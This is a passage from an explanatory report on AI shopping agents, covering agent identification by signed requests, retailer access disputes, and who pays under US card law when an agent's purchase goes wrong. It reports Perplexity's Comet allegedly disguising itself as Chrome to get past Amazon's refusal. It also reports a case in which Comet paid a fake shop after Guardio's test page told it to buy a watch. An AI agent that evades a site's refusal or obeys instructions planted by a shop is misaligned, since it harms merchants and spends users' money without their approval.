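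Amazon could fairly say that this differs from what it accuses Perplexity of, because Amazon says it will respect a retailer's decision to opt out, whereas Perplexity allegedly rewrote its browser to get around a refusal. But a retailer can't opt out of a listing it doesn't know about. Amazon expected Perplexity to reach an agreement with it first, and small shops might reasonably expect the same from Amazon.

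This also affects customers, because they have to make any return through a shop that may not have known it was taking part.

### Signed requests

A User-Agent header is only text, so Comet can call itself Chrome and a scammer's bot can call itself ChatGPT. Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove which company runs it. The company creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. The agent signs each request to a shop with the secret key, and the signature covers the shop's address and an expiry time. The shop looks up the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone copies the request and sends it to a different shop, or sends it after it expires. OpenAI built this kind of signature into its ChatGPT agent in 2025.

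A valid signature would address Amazon's complaint about disguise. It would not show that the user had approved the purchase, which AP2's mandates are meant to show, or that the agent had not been manipulated by a prompt injection. It would also give the shopper no information about the shop.

The bigger problem is that agent companies have good reason to sign their agents' requests only where they expect merchants to admit them, and to make the agents look like ordinary browsers everywhere else. An agent that identifies itself reliably is also easy to block, and Amazon wants both identification and the right to refuse. Educated Guesswork notes that proposals to give agents their own identity work less well when the site isn't cooperating. Agents would probably identify themselves more honestly if merchants promised to admit those that met published security rules.

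### Which businesses let agents in

Walmart and Etsy were willing to sell through ChatGPT, but Amazon has mostly kept outside agents away. In November 2025, Amazon added two OpenAI crawlers to the list of bots it tells to stay off its site, including the one ChatGPT uses to fetch live information when a user asks a question (Modern Retail, 2025). EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that these instructions are not legally binding and that bots can ignore them. If OpenAI's crawlers follow them, a user who asks ChatGPT for the cheapest laptop may get an answer that leaves out Amazon's current price.

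Amazon's position may be softening. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that few customers were buying through outside agents because the experience was "still not great". In November he said that Amazon had not ruled out admitting outside agents, but that they would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse by October, and shopping was its most common use, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. By late November, Herrera reports, Amazon and Meta were discussing a deal to connect Muse to Amazon's store, but might not reach one.

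The two main issues in those talks were search results and advertising. A deal could lead Amazon to trust Muse more, because it would give Muse Amazon's consent and presumably settle how Muse identifies itself. But if Meta has to show Amazon's sponsored products in return, users could have reason to trust Muse less.

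## Who pays when an agent's purchase goes wrong

When an agent buys the wrong shoes, the user may have a record of what they authorised, a right to dispute the charge, or a company's promise to compensate them. Only the promise establishes in advance that someone else will bear the loss. The record is evidence that can also count against the user, because a merchant could show the bank a signed approval when contesting a card dispute.

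GLEIF, a foundation that oversees identity codes for companies, argues (2026) that existing law can allocate liability for agents' payments, but that practical proof of who delegated what is missing. GLEIF has an interest in this conclusion because it works on identity systems, but better proof would settle many disputes about what a user allowed. It would not help when the user's permission is undisputed and the agent chose badly.

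### Promises and terms of use

In its announcements, OpenAI relies on other companies to fix purchases that go wrong. Under Instant Checkout, the merchant of record handled returns. Pogorelec reports that with ChatGPT Wallet, the user's card keeps its protections for "eligible disputes". Eligibility depends on card rules that predate AI shopping agents, not on OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on the day Wallet launched, are more direct. The section on dots and other agents reads, "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf." Users must give suitable instructions, monitor their accounts and "promptly raise any errors with the relevant financial institution or payment provider". OpenAI told consumers that they stay in control of purchases, and its terms treat that control as a reason to hold them responsible for the consequences. Wallet's separate terms also apply.

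OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover US consumers, provide the service "as is" and cap OpenAI's total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A $98 order falls under that cap. The main obstacle is that the user has accepted responsibility for the transaction and taken the service without a warranty, which makes it hard to say what OpenAI would owe them for. The limits apply only as far as the law permits, and a user can still bring an individual claim in small claims court.

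Google bases its case for safety on transaction records. The overview of AP2 lists four parties that might be accountable for a fraudulent or incorrect transaction: the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer. It then presents an audit trail as "aiding in dispute resolution". A bank could use the trail to find out which of the four made the mistake, but the overview doesn't say which of them should pay.

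Amazon's answer depends on which feature placed the order. Auto Buy orders come from Amazon's own store, and a customer who notices an unwanted one soon enough can cancel it. With Buy for Me, Amazon's software places the order but the brand handles returns, and Amazon's announcement includes no guarantee from Amazon if the brand refuses a refund. A small shop could therefore receive a return request because of a mistake by Amazon's software.

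In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba, objected that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect data and disclaim "any responsibility for data security". This is an opponent's description of the terms, and OpenAI does not warrant that users' content will be secure either. But if Kaba is right, a Comet user whose card details leaked would have trouble recovering the loss from Perplexity and would again depend on the bank.

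### The shoes are defective

Suppose an agent buys a pair of running shoes for $98 and the sole comes off in the first week. The user can go to the merchant, as they would after any other purchase. If the merchant refuses to help and the user paid by credit card, US law lets them raise the complaint against the card issuer too. The Truth in Lending Act provides this right in 15 U.S.C. § 1666i, and Regulation Z implements it in 12 CFR 1026.12(c).

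The user must first try in good faith to settle the matter with the merchant. The purchase must have cost more than $50, which this one did, and generally must have taken place in the user's home state or within 100 miles of their address. Where an online purchase "takes place" depends on state law, and this was uncertain before agents existed. The right covers only the part of the price that the user hasn't yet paid off.

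A debit card gives the user less protection than a credit card. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E, 12 CFR Part 1005, cover errors in transferring money, such as an unauthorised or incorrect payment. They give the user no right to reverse a correct payment because the shoes are bad. The user can still rely on warranty law, the merchant's returns policy and any dispute process the card network offers.

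The agent makes little difference in this case, so OpenAI's reliance on the merchant of record is reasonable, but it works only if the merchant is honest and reachable. According to Global News, Visa said in June that the agent would be able to use cards only at merchants OpenAI had approved. That should help if the approval involves real checks.

A false listing may also be easier to contest than an accurate one that the agent misread. If the merchant advertised cushioning that the shoes don't have, it hasn't delivered what it promised. A credit card charge for goods "not delivered as agreed" can count as a billing error under 12 CFR 1026.13(a)(3), provided the buyer hasn't accepted the goods.

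### The agent orders the wrong shoes

Suppose the user asked for road-running shoes under $100, and the agent ordered trail shoes for $98. The merchant described the shoes accurately and delivered them as ordered, so the user has no complaint against the merchant to raise with the card issuer. The user's only remaining argument is that the purchase was unauthorised.

That argument is weak for credit card purchases. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1602(p), a use is unauthorised only if the person making it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. The user gave the agent authority to buy shoes, and keeping the trail shoes would make it harder to claim they got no benefit.

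Debit-card rules are harsher on this point. Under 12 CFR 1005.2(m), a payment generally counts as authorised if the consumer gave the card or other means of access to the person who made it. Under the official commentary, if a family member or co-worker, for example, goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is liable until they tell the bank that this person may no longer use the account. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, warns that consumers who use agents may lose protection against unauthorised payments in the same way.

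Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a law firm that advises banks, warns that they "may unwittingly find themselves underwriting the risk" of agents' mistakes, because they are already liable for unauthorised transfers. An opinion piece in American Banker argues that banks may instead escape liability, leaving consumers unprotected. Both present these outcomes as possibilities, which is fair, since the rules were written with human helpers in mind.

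An AI agent isn't a person, so a bank deciding a card dispute might treat either the user or the AI company as the one who used the card. The user seems to lose in both cases. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the one who accessed Amazon. The court was interpreting anti-hacking laws, so its reasoning doesn't bind anyone in a card dispute. But if a bank applied the same reasoning, it would conclude that the user had made the purchase with a faulty tool. If it instead treated the AI company as the person using the card, the bank could reply that the user had given the company the card.

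The federal E-Sign Act gives users a little more room to dispute a purchase. Under 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h), a contract made by an electronic agent can be valid so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it binds. A user could argue that a purchase made against clear instructions is not attributable to them. That argument is more plausible when the agent broke a recorded limit than when it bought trail shoes under a mandate that said only "running shoes". Even then, the merchant could answer that it could not have known about the instructions.

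Visa has acknowledged the gap. Its executive Jack Forestell said the network would handle agents' purchases under the same basic rules as any others, starting with whether the consumer really intended to buy. He told Fortune that this might change where the consumer's intent and the merchant's processing were both in order but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". The trail shoes purchase fits that description. Forestell said Visa was changing its tokens and data collection to prevent the problem, but those changes don't commit it to refunding anyone when prevention fails.

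In practice, the user would probably return the shoes and might pay for postage. But many purchases can't be returned. If an agent bought the limited-run tickets in Google's example for the wrong night, they might be worthless to the user.

### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

American Express has gone further than Visa. In *The next generation of commerce*, it promises that "in the future" it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The protection is for US credit cards it issues itself. The agent must be registered with American Express and send it the purchase instructions the cardholder confirmed. The cardholder must first try to return the item where possible. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable costs of the mistake, in addition to the usual dispute rights.

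The trail shoes should qualify if the recorded instructions specified road shoes. But the company may refuse a claim when the instructions are subjective, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. Someone who asked for a "good" pair and got a poor one for $98 would probably get nothing. The exclusion is understandable, because without it people could blame the agent whenever they changed their minds. But it also removes cover from requests that rely on the agent's judgement, which is a large part of why people would use one.

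The promise was also provisional. When American Express released the first parts of its developer kit on April 14, 2026, the specification for registering agents was unfinished, and the company reserved the right to change the terms. ChatGPT Wallet became the kit's first integration in November. Integration does not by itself mean that a purchase is covered, though it makes Wallet an obvious candidate for the protection.

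Wallet's approval screen could also weaken the protection. American Express covers purchases that differ from what the cardholder confirmed. If a dot adds trail shoes to the order and the user approves the order without noticing them, the purchase may match the confirmed order exactly. The user would then have a weaker claim than someone who confirmed only the original instructions and never saw the cart.

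Luke Gebb, who leads global innovation at American Express, told Fortune (2026) that the company was taking on the cost because agents would improve and confident customers would bring more transactions to the network. This is a sensible bet for a company that earns money when people use its cards. OpenAI could make the same bet on its own agents, and it knows better than American Express how often they fail, but its terms make the user responsible.

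A New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports on a survey by Darwinium, a fraud-prevention company, in which 39% of respondents said the AI company should be liable, 20% the user, 14% the merchant or platform, and 11% the bank or payment processor. Another 15% wanted liability shared according to the circumstances.

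### Nobody approved the charge

The law is much clearer if a thief uses the card number to buy the $98 shoes. 15 U.S.C. § 1643 limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The cardholder can also report the charge as a billing error, but the issuer must receive written notice within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge.

Liability on a debit card depends on how quickly the user reports a problem. Under 12 CFR 1005.6, it is at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning that the card was lost or stolen. It can rise to $500 if they wait longer and the delay lets further charges through. If they don't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, they can lose whatever a thief takes after the 60 days. An unauthorised charge is easier to overlook among many small orders placed by an agent, so OpenAI's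 instruction to monitor accounts is good advice, though it also shifts responsibility to the user.

The case is harder when an agent pays without asking, as Comet sometimes did when Guardio told it to buy an Apple Watch from a fake shop. A credit-card user could dispute the charge because no watch arrived, without proving that the agent lacked authority. A debit-card user has no equivalent right under Regulation E and would have to argue that the payment was unauthorised. The bank could reply that the user had let Comet use the card.

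But if the fake shop later made further charges with the stolen number, the user would be in much the same position as any other victim of card theft. Under the commentary to Regulation E, a payment is unauthorised if the person making it obtained the means of access by fraud.

A good record would help the user here. If every genuine purchase leaves a signed approval, a missing approval is strong evidence that nobody approved the charge.

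### The banks' warning and the regulators

On September 22, 2026, six banks (Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank) published principles for agentic shopping. They said the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They wrote that consumers worry agents will buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to fraud, and "are not sure whether they will be protected".

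The banks were particularly concerned about agents that ask for card details and type them into websites. ChatGPT Wallet, which arrived seven weeks later, avoids this by using tokens. The banks also feared that agents would push users towards payment methods with weaker protection. This is a serious concern because credit and debit cards carry different protections, and a user who lets an agent choose between them could lose a right they didn't know they had.

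They planned to ask policymakers to require disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction, more openness about how agents decide, and safeguards for customers' data. They also wanted consumers and merchants to be free to choose among services that work together. These requests are reasonable, but none would settle who pays for the trail shoes. Disclosure could even help a bank reject a dispute by showing that the customer's own agent made the purchase.

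Banks also have their own interests. In October, Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase said that they were restricting agents' access to customers' accounts. Bank of America first wanted to establish who is liable for payments that AI authorises. But US lenders had also told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Such transfers would often benefit customers at the banks' expense.

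In November, Citi went further and changed its online terms. If a customer gives an outside agent access to an account, Citi treats everything the agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. These terms concern agents that enter a bank account, not agents that pay a shop by card, but they show that at least one large bank wants customers to be responsible for what their agents do.

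The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, based on a survey of 100 finance and risk managers at online retailers, calls liability unresolved. The trade body expects the Mills Review at the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, to address it. UK law would not help much with a $98 order. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit-card issuer share the merchant's liability, but only for items that cost more than £100. It also would not help if the merchant shipped what the agent ordered, because the merchant would not be liable.

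Regulators are examining whether banks are unfairly trying to make customers liable for what AI agents do, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (December 7, 2026). US banks can do this by contract only to a limited extent, because 15 U.S.C. § 1693l bars agreements that waive a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If a hacker's transfer is legally unauthorised, Citi can't make the customer pay for it by changing its terms. But a customer who has read those terms may not realise this, and may never dispute the charge.
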